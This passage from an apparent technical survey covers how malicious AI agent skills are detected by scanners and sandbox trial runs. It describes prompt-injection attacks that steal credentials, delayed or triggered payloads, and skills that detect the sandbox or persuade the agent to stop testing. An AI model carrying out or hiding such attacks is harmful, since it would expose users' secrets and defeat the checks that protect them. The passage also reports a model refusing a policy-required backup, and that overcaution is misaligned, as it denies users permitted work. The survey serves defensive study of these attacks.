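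Two further theorems drop the earlier limit on the filter's computing time and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient computation. But they require the model either to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker can use. That assumption might hold for a model whose developer deliberately built in a backdoor, but not for one that merely follows instructions too readily. A related result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, under further assumptions about which edits the hidden message can survive.

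The theorems therefore rule out a filter guaranteed to work for every possible model. They do not show that a judge must miss the attacks found in public registries, most of which use readable text. The assumption about computing time is the one operators can influence, because a small, fast judge in front of a much more powerful agent comes closer to the first theorem's conditions than a slow, thorough one does.

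## Trial runs in a sandbox

A trial run shows what happens when an agent uses a skill, which a model reading the script can only predict. The package's wording matters less here, because a skill that steals a password still has to read it and send it somewhere. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Cloak and Detonate* that disguised malicious skills usually got past static scanners and still worked. Their trial-run system, SkillDetonate, detected almost as many disguised attacks as undisguised ones. But a trial run can't detect the many attacks that show no sign during the test.

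### One trial run, step by step

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a procedure for testing skills that static analysis has flagged. For example, the analysis might flag a skill for managing code repositories because it appears to read the user's private login key and send it to an outside server.

The auditor sets up a disposable machine with limits on its computing power, network use and running time, then adds an invented user's files, including a decoy login key in the usual place. The key opens nothing and contains a string unique to that run. If the string appears in outgoing traffic, the auditor knows which skill leaked it and in which run.

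The auditor then installs the skill and gives the agent an ordinary request that calls for the key, such as a task in a private repository. The request does not mention security. The agent has to load the skill as a user's agent would, because running only the scripts would miss an attack written in SKILL.md.

During the run, monitoring software records the agent's tool calls, the files it opens, the programs it starts and the servers it contacts. SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox that Liu and colleagues used in their study of dependency steering, also decrypts traffic to inspect what leaves the machine.

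Fixed rules then determine whether the record supports the original suspicion. The finding is "confirmed" if the decoy key left the machine. It is "refuted" only if the agent demonstrably reached the suspicious step under full monitoring and the key did not leave. If the agent refused, ran out of time or never reached the step, the result is "inconclusive". People make the final decision about the skill. The researchers tested 2,473 flagged ClawHub skills this way, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious.

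An auditor who tests a skill only by running the agent with it could blame the skill for something the agent always does. *Beyond Maliciousness* reports control runs without the skill for a small group of skills, and the agent used a shell and read environment settings in every one.

### Giving the skill a reason to misbehave

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a file organiser with a rule that sends certain settings files away for "review". The skill would seem harmless if run on a folder of holiday photos. The attack becomes visible only if the folder contains a file the rule targets, such as one with login details.

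Their system therefore designs each test around the skill. A language model lists the tools the skill might use and the data it might access, then writes ordinary requests that would involve them. The system prepares the files, decoy credentials and saved memories that each request needs. If the skill needs an email program that the sandbox lacks, a stand-in accepts and records the skill's commands. When a run fails for technical reasons, another model diagnoses the problem and tries again, so that the system does not mistake a crash for good behaviour.

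On 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, Lan and Xiao's system caught 88% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the benign ones. The most accurate static scanner in the comparison caught 70% and wrongly flagged 12%. A version of that scanner with a language model caught 98% but wrongly flagged 90%. Lan and Xiao's system used knowledge of common attacks to choose its tests and interpret the results. Without that knowledge, it caught 82% and wrongly flagged 16%.

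### SkillDetonate: following a secret through the run

Conventional malware sandboxes monitor the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. Ji and colleagues point out that this is not enough for skills. A skill can write new instructions during the run, which take effect only if the agent reads them. Stolen data can also pass through the language model, where the operating system can't trace it.

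SkillDetonate treats every file that the skill adds to its own folder as part of the skill. If a new file looks like written instructions, the system gives it to the agent in the same session, and the agent follows it as if it had come with the package.

SkillDetonate tracks stolen data by controlling what the agent and its programs receive when they open a file. The skill's own files open normally. A sensitive file, such as a login key, returns a unique marker like "#data1" instead of its contents. Other files outside the skill's folder appear not to exist.

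Suppose a skill tells the agent to include the user's cloud credentials in a diagnostic report. The agent opens the credentials file, receives the marker "#data1" and copies it into the report. The marker appears nowhere else, so finding it in the agent's text shows that the text draws on the credentials. A script then compresses the report and uploads it. The marker is no longer readable in the compressed file, but SkillDetonate also tracks which programs read which files. Once a program has read a marked file, the system treats every file that program writes afterwards as marked, so it can still trace the data after compression or encryption. Within a single program, the system tracks the marked value itself.

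Two policies decide the verdict:

- **Confidentiality:** marked data must not reach a server outside a list of trusted destinations.
- **Integrity:** once the agent has read the skill, the skill may cause changes only in approved folders, such as its own. It also must not install, download or run programs from untrusted sources.

If the run breaks either policy, SkillDetonate reports the skill as malicious. The agent's opinion of the skill does not count.

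The results therefore depend heavily on the lists of trusted servers and approved folders. For example, if the harmless weather skill kept its access key in a protected settings file, sending the key to the weather service would break the confidentiality policy unless that service was on the trusted list.

### How well SkillDetonate works

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on skills from SkillJect, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. They used 150 malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms, and 150 benign test cases. SkillDetonate detected 98.0% of the original attacks and 96.7% across all three forms, with a false-positive rate of 2.0%. It detected 89.3% of attacks in a fourth form, which used a disguise developed by other researchers, lowering the average across all four forms to 94.8%.

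For comparison, the researchers asked an agent with the same software and model whether each skill was malicious. It recognised only 55.3% of the original attacks, far fewer than running the skills revealed.

The researchers also removed each of the two main components in turn.

| Version | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without markers | 95.8% | 16.0% |
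| Without carrying out new instructions | 74.7% | 0.7% |

The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, the system can't distinguish a benign skill that opens a sensitive file and uses the internet from one that sends that file over the internet. Carrying out new instructions matters most for skills whose real instructions appear only during the run. When the system didn't carry them out, detection of those skills fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

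The second test used real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes 703 skills found in public registries. Ji and colleagues tested only the 622 whose attacks could work on a single Linux machine. SkillDetonate detected 87.6% of these in their original form and 87.3% across the original and two disguised forms. The detection rate is more likely to be too high than too low for all 703 skills, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, because SkillDetonate would probably miss attacks that cannot run in its sandbox. If it missed all 81 excluded skills, the rate would be about 77%.

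Cisco's scanner did better on the undisguised real skills, detecting 98.6%. Trial runs therefore have an advantage mainly against disguised attacks, and attackers in public registries have seldom needed much disguise so far.

SkillDetonate averaged 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. At that speed, testing the 67,453 skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* once would take about 119 days on one machine, or a little over a day on 100. That seems practical for a large registry that tests each version once.

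### When the agent ignores the instruction

In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so there was no harmful behaviour to detect. Others needed a server, access key or account that the sandbox did not provide. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit.

Repeating the test gives the agent more chances to follow the instruction. Let p be the probability that it does so in one run. The probability that it ignores the instruction in all of n independent runs is then (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once, an auditor needs enough runs to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05 or less. The table shows how many runs this takes for example values of p, and how long they would take at 153 seconds each.

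| p | Runs needed | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.427 | 6 | 15 minutes |
| 0.085 | 34 | 87 minutes |
| 0.02 | 149 | 6.3 hours |
| 0 | No number is enough | – |

The values 0.427 and 0.085 are realistic, since they are close to the rates for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in *MMSkillRisk*.

If the attack requires something missing from the test, such as a particular file, p is zero and repeating the run does not help, but changing the task or the files might. Ji and colleagues recommend repeating runs with differently worded requests. Each run should also start from a clean machine, as in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026), which measures how often an attack succeeds within a given number of independent runs.

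A benchmark's average success rate may be the wrong value of p for a particular skill. Suppose an agent always obeys 85 out of 1,000 malicious skills and never obeys the other 915. The average rate is 8.5%, but running each skill 34 times would catch only those 85. The calculation works for skills that the agent sometimes obeys, and an auditor can't know in advance which skills those are.

Repeating runs can also produce more false alarms. If a benign skill had an independent 2% chance of triggering an alarm in each run, 34 runs would flag it at least once about half the time. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the same few skills are likely to cause false alarms repeatedly. A false-positive rate measured on single runs does not apply to an audit that runs each skill many times.

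### Refusals as evidence

A cautious agent is safer to work with, but it makes a poor detector if auditors count only completed attacks. If the chance of completion, p, is 0.085, a single run would miss the attack more than nine times out of ten. Such a count would also leave out the best evidence when the agent recognised the attack and explained why it refused.

Existing systems differ in how they treat unfinished attacks. *From Instructions to Exploits* classes a refusal as inconclusive, so the skill is neither called safe nor flagged. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky third-party skills, counts a dangerous action if the agent attempts it, even if the sandbox blocks the effect. This misses dangerous actions that the agent decides not to attempt. *The Devil Wears Markdown* gives points even for dangerous actions that the agent skipped, provided they can be traced to the skill's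 files.

Lan and Xiao's system can also label a skill malicious when the agent refuses to carry out the harmful action. In one of their tests, the user asked for help with a report, and the skill told the agent to run a script. The agent read the script first, found that it could send a file of login details to an outside server, and refused to run it. No data left the machine, but the system still labelled the skill malicious because it contained the harmful code and the task could have led the agent to run it.

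When an agent refuses to act during a trial run, the run is partly a review by a language model, with the same risk of error. For example, in SKILL-INJECT, Claude Opus 4.5 refused to make a backup that the company's policy required. A refusal should therefore count as evidence only if the agent points to a specific instruction or piece of code that an auditor can check.

The other option is to test skills with a more obedient agent. Obedience does little harm in a well-isolated sandbox with no real secrets, and it makes attacks easier to see. Ji and colleagues propose training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, much as malware analysts force programs to run code paths they would not normally take. However, such an agent's behaviour would not predict how often the user's own agent would follow malicious instructions.

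### AgentTrap: what agents do with malicious skills

*AgentTrap* uses trial runs to measure how agents respond to malicious skills. Of its 141 tasks, 91 use a malicious skill and 50 use a benign one. Ten of the malicious skills come from ClawHub, where they had many downloads. The researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills, covering 16 kinds of harm.

In every task, the user makes an ordinary request. In one, the user wants to send a test email, and the skill's template adds a hidden recipient. In another, the user wants a recording transcribed, and the skill's script also sends part of the transcript to an outside address. The sandbox replaces real servers and credentials with harmless substitutes.

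Before each run, the researchers specify what would count as a successful attack, such as the hidden recipient appearing in the saved email. They use fixed checks to detect this evidence where possible. In less clear cases, GPT-5.4-mini judges the record and has to cite the relevant parts. A run counts as blocked only if the agent or its application explicitly stopped the attack. If the agent never reached the malicious step or the evidence was unclear, the run counts as neither a successful attack nor a block.

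The researchers tested models in a minimal setup with basic tools and in full agent applications. The "Either" column adds successful and blocked attacks to give the number of skills an auditor could have flagged by counting both.

| Model | Setup | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Either, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Minimal | 58 | 1 | 59 |
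| Tencent HY3 Preview | Minimal | 48 | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 89 |

The table leaves out two results from OpenClaw, which the researchers consider unreliable and which add up to 100 tasks instead of 91.

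Refusals can help an auditor identify malicious skills. With Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, counting only successful attacks would have caught 33 of the 91 malicious skills, while counting blocked attacks as well would have caught 89. Sonnet refused none of the 50 benign tasks in the same setup. A real audit would probably do worse, because AgentTrap's checks were designed to look for attacks that were already known.

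The application also made a large difference. Attacks on Claude Haiku succeeded 27 times in the minimal setup and 72 times in Claude Code. In the full application, the agent got far enough through the task to encounter the attack, while 56 of the 91 minimal runs were inconclusive. The difference therefore doesn't show that Claude Code made Haiku more susceptible. A trial run with a simplified agent may look clean only because the agent couldn't use the skill properly.

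The researchers also gave Sonnet the saved preferences of a developer who dislikes confirmation prompts and security advice. Blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, which the researchers take as evidence that a user's standing instructions affect security. That is plausible, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and differences this small could easily be chance.

Before running the agents, the researchers tried several static scanners on the same skills. The best outside scanner, which combined pattern rules with a language model, flagged 50 of the 91 malicious skills and 4 of the 50 benign ones. The researchers' own LLM judge flagged 80 of the malicious skills and 2 of the benign ones. So a language model can find most of these attacks by reading the files if asked the right question, although the people who wrote this judge's prompt also designed most of the attacks.

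### Why a clean run does not prove a skill safe

A single run uses only a small part of what a skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* ran all but three of 6,309 skills, whether or not they looked suspicious. About half of the skills appeared able to use a shell, but the agent used one in only about one run in twelve. Static analysis flagged 303 skills as likely threats, the trial runs flagged 44, and only 11 were flagged by both. These counts do not show which method was more accurate, because the researchers, most of whom work for the company that built the scanner, had not finished checking the flagged skills.

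Some code never runs in a test. The same researchers found a group of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in those skills mentions the script, so the agent never ran it. A person or a scanner that reads every file could still find it.

Other attacks wait for a trigger, such as a date, a word in the user's request or a particular file. In Lan and Xiao's report example, the script checked the text for certain words before acting. Auditors can run targeted tests with triggers they have guessed or found in the code, but they can't test every possible condition. This is also why the study of 98,380 skills left thousands unresolved after 60-second runs.

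The harm may also come after the test ends. *MalSkillBench* describes a real skill that, after one use, made every later agent session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks at different stages of a skill's use, found that agents were less likely to refuse when the preparation and the harm happened at different times. A trial run therefore needs to include a check of what the skill has changed and, ideally, a second session.

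A malicious skill may also behave well because it detects the sandbox, as conventional malware has done for years. Ji and colleagues warn that skills make this problem worse, because an attacker can use a skill's instructions to have the agent check whether it is being tested or to try to persuade the agent to stop. SkillDetonate may be easy to recognise, since most ordinary files on its machine appear to be missing. More realistic and varied test machines would make the sandbox harder to detect, but attackers can keep looking for differences.

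Even if a skill has no triggers and doesn't detect the sandbox, clean runs only put an upper limit on how often an attack is likely to occur. If an agent completes 34 independent runs without incident, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. If 1,000 people then used the skill once each under the same conditions, around 80 could be harmed.

It is also theoretically impossible for a detector to classify every program correctly as malicious or safe. Ji and colleagues trace this limit to work on computer viruses that Fred Cohen published in 1987. If such a detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then behaves harmlessly if the answer is "malicious" and attacks if the answer is "safe". Either answer would be wrong. Unlike the theorems on prompt filters, this argument does not depend on how much computing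 time the detector has, and it applies to static review as well as trial runs.

The argument concerns a program written to contradict its own detector, so it does not imply that detectors must miss many real attacks. It also assumes that the detector must always answer "malicious" or "safe". A detector that can answer "inconclusive" avoids the contradiction, but someone must then decide, without a clear verdict, whether to install the skill.

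## False alarms, disagreement and combined evidence

Most people who install a skill don't audit it themselves. They see whatever verdicts the registry publishes, often from several scanners that examined the same files, and these verdicts seldom agree. Because malicious skills are rare, even a scanner that does well in tests can raise dozens of false alarms for every attack it finds.

### Which scanners run where

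In their November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues listed the scanners that five registries use.

| Registry | Scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | ClawHub's own rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
| skillmd.com | SkillMD Review, Cisco's skill-scanner, SkillSpector |
| skillsmp.com | None |
| skills.rest | None |

The three scanners on skills.sh run only as remote services, so outsiders can't examine how they work. ClawHub's scanning setup has changed over time. According to Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, ClawHub used VirusTotal, its own static rules and SkillSpector in May 2026. ClawScan then weighed their results and information about the skill's origin, and gave a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

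Scanners flag a large share of the skills on ClawHub. Yang and colleagues had SkillSpector results for roughly 84,600 skills, and the tool advised against installing 45.8% of them. AI-Infra-Guard reported at least one high-risk problem in 28.0% of a similar number.

### How rarely the scanners agree

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They gathered the verdicts that ClawHub and skills.sh had published, and added results from Cisco's scanner and an analysis by GPT-5.3. The table shows the share of skills that each check flagged.

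| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |

All five skills.sh checks covered the same 27,111 skills, and at least one check flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one check, 1,629 by two, 540 by three and 168 by four. All five agreed on just 33 skills, or 0.12% of the 27,111. The GPT-5.3 analysis flagged a third of the skills that Cisco flagged, while Cisco flagged only a tenth of those that GPT-5.3 did.

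On ClawHub, Koc and colleagues found the same pattern in 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.75% and the static rules 6.6%. Most flagged skills (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged 468, or 0.69% of the whole collection. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners, so they agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

VirusTotal's rate is far below the 36.2% in Holzbauer and colleagues' earlier data from the same registry, ClawHub. Neither paper explains the difference, but the registry had grown about fourfold in between, and the scanner may also have changed.

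Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal mainly checks files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks for excessive access and poorly disclosed behaviour. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 that ClawScan labelled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. These figures can't show which scanner was right, because ClawScan is a language model that was given the scanners' results.

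Some cases also show that "malicious" has no settled meaning. One skill openly copies meeting notes to local files, using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, while ClawScan rated it clean. Both results are reasonable, since the skill's access is sensitive but disclosed. ClawScan labeled another skill malicious because it promotes ways for automated browsers to avoid bot detection, although the person who installs it may not be the one it harms.

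Combining flags carelessly makes false alarms more common. On skills.sh, 19.3% of skills drew a flag from at least one of the registry's scanners. If one flagged skill is enough to flag its whole repository, the share rises to 45.9% of repositories, and to 61.4% of those with widely installed skills. A repository with many skills has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

### What the surrounding repository adds

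Scanners usually examine a skill by itself, although many skills belong to larger projects. A request for a database password looks less strange in the repository of a database tool.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many flagged skills still looked suspicious when checked against the project they belonged to. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high-risk, drew 3,000 combinations of skill and repository at random, and were able to copy the repository for 2,887. They compared each skill with the project's documentation and code, and assessed whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about one US cent per case, which a registry could easily afford.

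The result suggests that most of these flags have an innocent explanation, but it doesn't show that 99.5% of the flagged skills are safe. The check covered at most three code files per project and at most 100 lines of each. It also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository to compare. Two reviewers judged all 18 repositories they inspected to be benign, but with a sample that small, nearly a fifth of the repositories could still be malicious.

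An attacker can also control the repository. In the Paperclip campaign, the attacker copied a real project, so the surrounding code and documentation would have matched the malicious skills well. A repository that matches the skill is therefore a good reason to lower a flag's priority, but not to delete the flag.

### How a test set gets its labels

Counting false alarms requires a set of skills already labelled as malicious or benign. *MalSkillBench* has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The malicious set includes 3,214 skills generated for the benchmark, each admitted only after a trial run.

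A language model with its refusals removed wrote each malicious skill by adding a known kind of attack to a harmless skill. It also listed signs that would reveal the attack, such as a particular server or file. A coding agent then used the skill in a sandbox that recorded network connections, file access and the programs it started. The skill passed if a listed sign appeared in the record, or if a second model was at least 70% confident that the malicious behaviour had occurred. If the skill failed, the first model received an explanation and tried again. In the end, 85.6% of the candidates passed.

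The labels are best supported for attacks that use code, because these leave traces such as a connection to the attacker's server. Prose attacks leave no such trace, so their labels depend mainly on the second model's reading of the agent's reply. A skill also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused, so the set can include attacks that never worked. Two researchers checked 300 generated skills by hand and disputed none of the labels. But each run was limited to six minutes, so delayed attacks are probably underrepresented.

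Another weakness is that two accounts published 569 (81%) of the benchmark's 703 real malicious skills, which came from 50 ClawHub accounts in total. Of the 703 skills, 86.6% were designed to deliver malware, usually by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite.

Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills, which left 193. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 148 as malicious. They also reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed, and agreed on only 95. They considered 34 benign and 28 risky or unclear, because they required evidence that the author meant to harm the user. Liu and colleagues also required signs of intentional abuse and had the records of trial runs, so it isn't obvious which count is right. If the stricter count is correct, the confirmed rate in that collection falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%.

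### What the scanners caught in MalSkillBench

The table shows five of the twelve scanner configurations in *MalSkillBench*. The figure for Sentry's scanner on real skills is a minimum, calculated from its results on the four most common behaviours.

| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, real skills only | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
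| Cisco with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal looks nearly useless on the full benchmark but very good on the real skills, because most of those deliver malware. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole passwords or keys. Someone who compared scanners on the real skills alone would be measuring how well they recognised a few past campaigns.

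Attacks in prose were harder for most scanners to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in prose. Sentry caught 97.6% of the prose attacks, so the paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its abstract that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Sentry's main weakness was its 937 false alarms.

The researchers also paired tools made for other purposes: scanners for ordinary software packages and filters for prompt injection. When a flag from either tool was enough, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged every benign one. Requiring both tools to flag a skill eliminated false alarms for a few pairs, but those pairs caught no more than 5% of malicious skills. Adding one tool of each kind to Sentry or AI-Infra-Guard, and requiring all three to flag a skill, lowered the false-positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6% but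 also lowered recall to about 36%.

According to *MalSkillBench*, voting among detectors fails because the evidence of malice often lies in how a skill's code, instructions and stated task relate to each other. A package scanner and a prompt-injection filter each examine only part of this, and counting their votes does not show how the parts relate. Combining the underlying evidence before reaching any verdict may work better.

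### Static findings, a trial run and a model together

*The Devil Wears Markdown*, published in November 2026, describes a system that combines static and runtime evidence. The system first uses static rules to list suspicious text and code. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then uses the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, with instructions to skip dangerous actions and record what it skipped. A group of language-model agents uses both sets of evidence to decide whether the skill is malicious.

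The system summarises the trial run in a score from 0 to 100. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity. The system multiplies these points by a factor for the quality of the evidence, from 0.45 for an unsupported remark by the agent to 1.15 for an action that several records confirm. It then combines the patterns:

score = min(100, highest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the other patterns + bonus)

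The bonus for independent evidence is up to 15 points. Suppose a skill's instructions tell the agent to upload a private file, and the agent skips the step. This is a severe pattern with a clear source in the skill, so it scores 100 × 0.85 = 85. A medium pattern that also has a clear source scores 70 × 0.70 = 49 and adds 4.9 to the total. A bonus of 5 brings the total to 94.9, far above the threshold of 35. The researchers chose these numbers by judgement and did not test how much the results depend on them.

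They developed the system on 560 skills and tested it on 140 others, 80 malicious and 60 benign.

| System | Recall | False alarms, out of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default | 0.91 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco with Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 40 | 0.72 |
| New system, skill content only | 0.68 | 21 | 0.70 |
| New system, content and static evidence | 0.35 | 3 | 0.50 |
| New system, content and runtime evidence | 0.79 | 5 | 0.85 |
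| New system, all evidence | 0.85 | 5 | 0.89 |

The full system caught 68 malicious skills and raised 5 false alarms, while Cisco's default scanner caught 73 and raised 33. With its language model turned on, Cisco's scanner also caught 68 but raised eight times as many false alarms as the full system.

This comparison is unfair to Cisco, whose scanner used a model with 8 billion parameters. The new system used a 122-billion-parameter model for planning and the final decision, and Claude Opus 4.8 in the sandbox. Cisco's scanner had a false-positive rate of 67% here, but 17% to 18% with three stronger models in Yang and colleagues' tests. The test skills also differed, but the small model probably explains a good part of the gap.

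The last four rows are better evidence, because the same models made the decision each time. Runtime evidence helped most, raising F1 from 0.70 to 0.85. Static evidence alone lowered it to 0.50, because the system flagged so few skills that it missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. The paper does not explain why. The model may have treated a lack of serious static findings as a sign of safety. Adding static findings to the runtime evidence caught five more malicious skills and raised no new false alarms, though a difference of five could be chance.

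Even here, the gain may come only partly from running the skill, because the sandbox agent also reported which instructions it considered too dangerous to follow. A fairer test would also give the system Opus 4.8's opinion of the files, formed without running the skill.

Extra evidence can still lead to a wrong verdict. In one false alarm, a research skill used a standard installation command and sent an access key to the service the key was for. The trial run scored 27.5, below the threshold, and the system labelled the installation command benign in one of its findings, but its final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92.

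The researchers ran each skill only once and did not test attacks designed to evade their system. Two-thirds of the benign skills in their whole collection came from a curated public list, and they did not check these for malware. Some apparent false alarms from any scanner in the table could therefore be correct detections.

### What 5 false alarms in 60 means for a registry

Even if these results are accurate, most of the system's flags on a public registry would probably be false alarms. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed, a registry of 100,000 skills contains 160 malicious ones. With a recall of 0.85, the full system would catch 136 of them. It would also flag 5 in every 60 benign skills, or 8,320 of the 99,840. Only 136 of about 8,450 flags would be correct, a precision of 1.6%, compared with 93% in the test, where 57% of the skills were malicious.

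For half the flags to be right, the system could raise only 136 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.14%. This is roughly one-sixtieth of the measured rate, and a test with 60 benign skills is too small to detect it. Researchers would need to scan about 2,200 benign skills without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a scanner had reached this rate.

The same calculation for other scanners, using their published test results, gives the following.

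| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 160 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 157 | 23,388 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 139 | 15,475 | 0.9% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*, full system | 136 | 8,320 | 1.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 46 | 2,047 | 2.2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 149 | 6,272 | 2.3% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% |

The skill-vetter figures come from Yang and colleagues, who tested six scanners on 1,477 skills. They found that skill-vetter, a set of review instructions for a coding agent, was the most accurate. SkillDetonate's false-positive rate of 2.0% would still produce about 2,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless skills scanned.

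VirusTotal's 26% probably overstates its performance. The benign skills in *MalSkillBench* had already passed ClawHub's screening, which used VirusTotal, so they would seldom have included skills that VirusTotal flags. On ClawHub itself, VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of skills.

If 1% of skills were malicious, about 9% of the full system's flags would be correct. If 11.9% were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub during the February campaign, 58% would be correct. A flag therefore deserves much more weight during a known campaign than in an ordinary week.

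### Why test results may not carry over

These calculations assume that a scanner makes errors at the same rate on a registry as in a test. Results for Cisco's scanner without a language model suggest that this assumption is unreliable.

| Test | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | 36% | 12% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 36% | 10% |
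| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers turned findings into a verdict. *The Devil Wears Markdown* flagged a skill if it had one alert of any severity, while Yang and colleagues counted only high or critical findings. The rest of the variation comes from differences in scanner settings and in the skills scanned.

The last row comes from *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite its similar name. It contains 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, and the scanners received only each skill's main instruction text. The researchers also trained simple text classifiers to study how they perform on skills from an unfamiliar source.

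The best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the collection was split at random into training and test data. When whole sources were kept out of the training data and used for testing, the rate rose to 62.4%, while recall stayed at 95.6%. The classifier had evidently learned to treat unfamiliar styles of harmless skill as malicious. The second test is closer to real use because a registry constantly receives skills from new authors. Commercial scanners don't learn from the benchmark in this way, but their developers also adjust rules and prompts using the skills they have.

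A registry's flag rate is a rough check on the false-alarm rate measured in a test. If only a few skills per thousand are malicious, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the two rates should be close. With a language model, SkillSpector wrongly flagged 7% to 22% of benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test, but it advised against installing 45.8% of skills on ClawHub. The comparison is imperfect, because SkillSpector rates risk as well as malice and ClawHub may use different settings. Still, it suggests that the benign skills in the test were easier to classify than those on ClawHub.

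Language-model scanners can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next, and a user normally sees the result of only one run. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with the same model. Overall accuracy was usually stable, but AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills they had re-examined from Liu and colleagues' collection, and SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57.4%.

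### Scanners as a first filter

The security company Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026) that its test got deliberately malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three skills.sh scanners. It concludes that nobody should rely on a scanner to decide whom to trust, and it expects better scanners to help only "at the margins". It recommends that organisations use curated collections, fix the versions they install and control who can change them.

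The advice about curated collections is sound, but scanners are more useful than that last remark suggests, at least against attackers who make little effort to hide. In the registry of 100,000 skills, the full system would leave about 91,500 unflagged, 24 of them malicious. Someone who installed only unflagged skills would be about one-sixth as likely to get a malicious one as someone who chose at random. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that current scanners give "meaningful protection".

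A filter also makes further checks practical. In *SkillScreen* (2026), a model scores each skill's text before anyone uses the skill, and skills with high scores go to a person for review. Reviewing all 8,456 flagged skills in the example at ten minutes each would take about 1,400 hours. A second automated check with the same error rates would reduce the list to about 809 skills, 116 of them malicious, and the review time to about 135 hours, but it would miss 20 more attacks.

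That estimate optimistically assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. One scanner flagged a telephone skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, the data-theft rules that cause this error produced 28 of the 34 critical findings. A second scanner with similar rules would repeat the error, so the second check should use different evidence, such as a trial run or a look at the repository.

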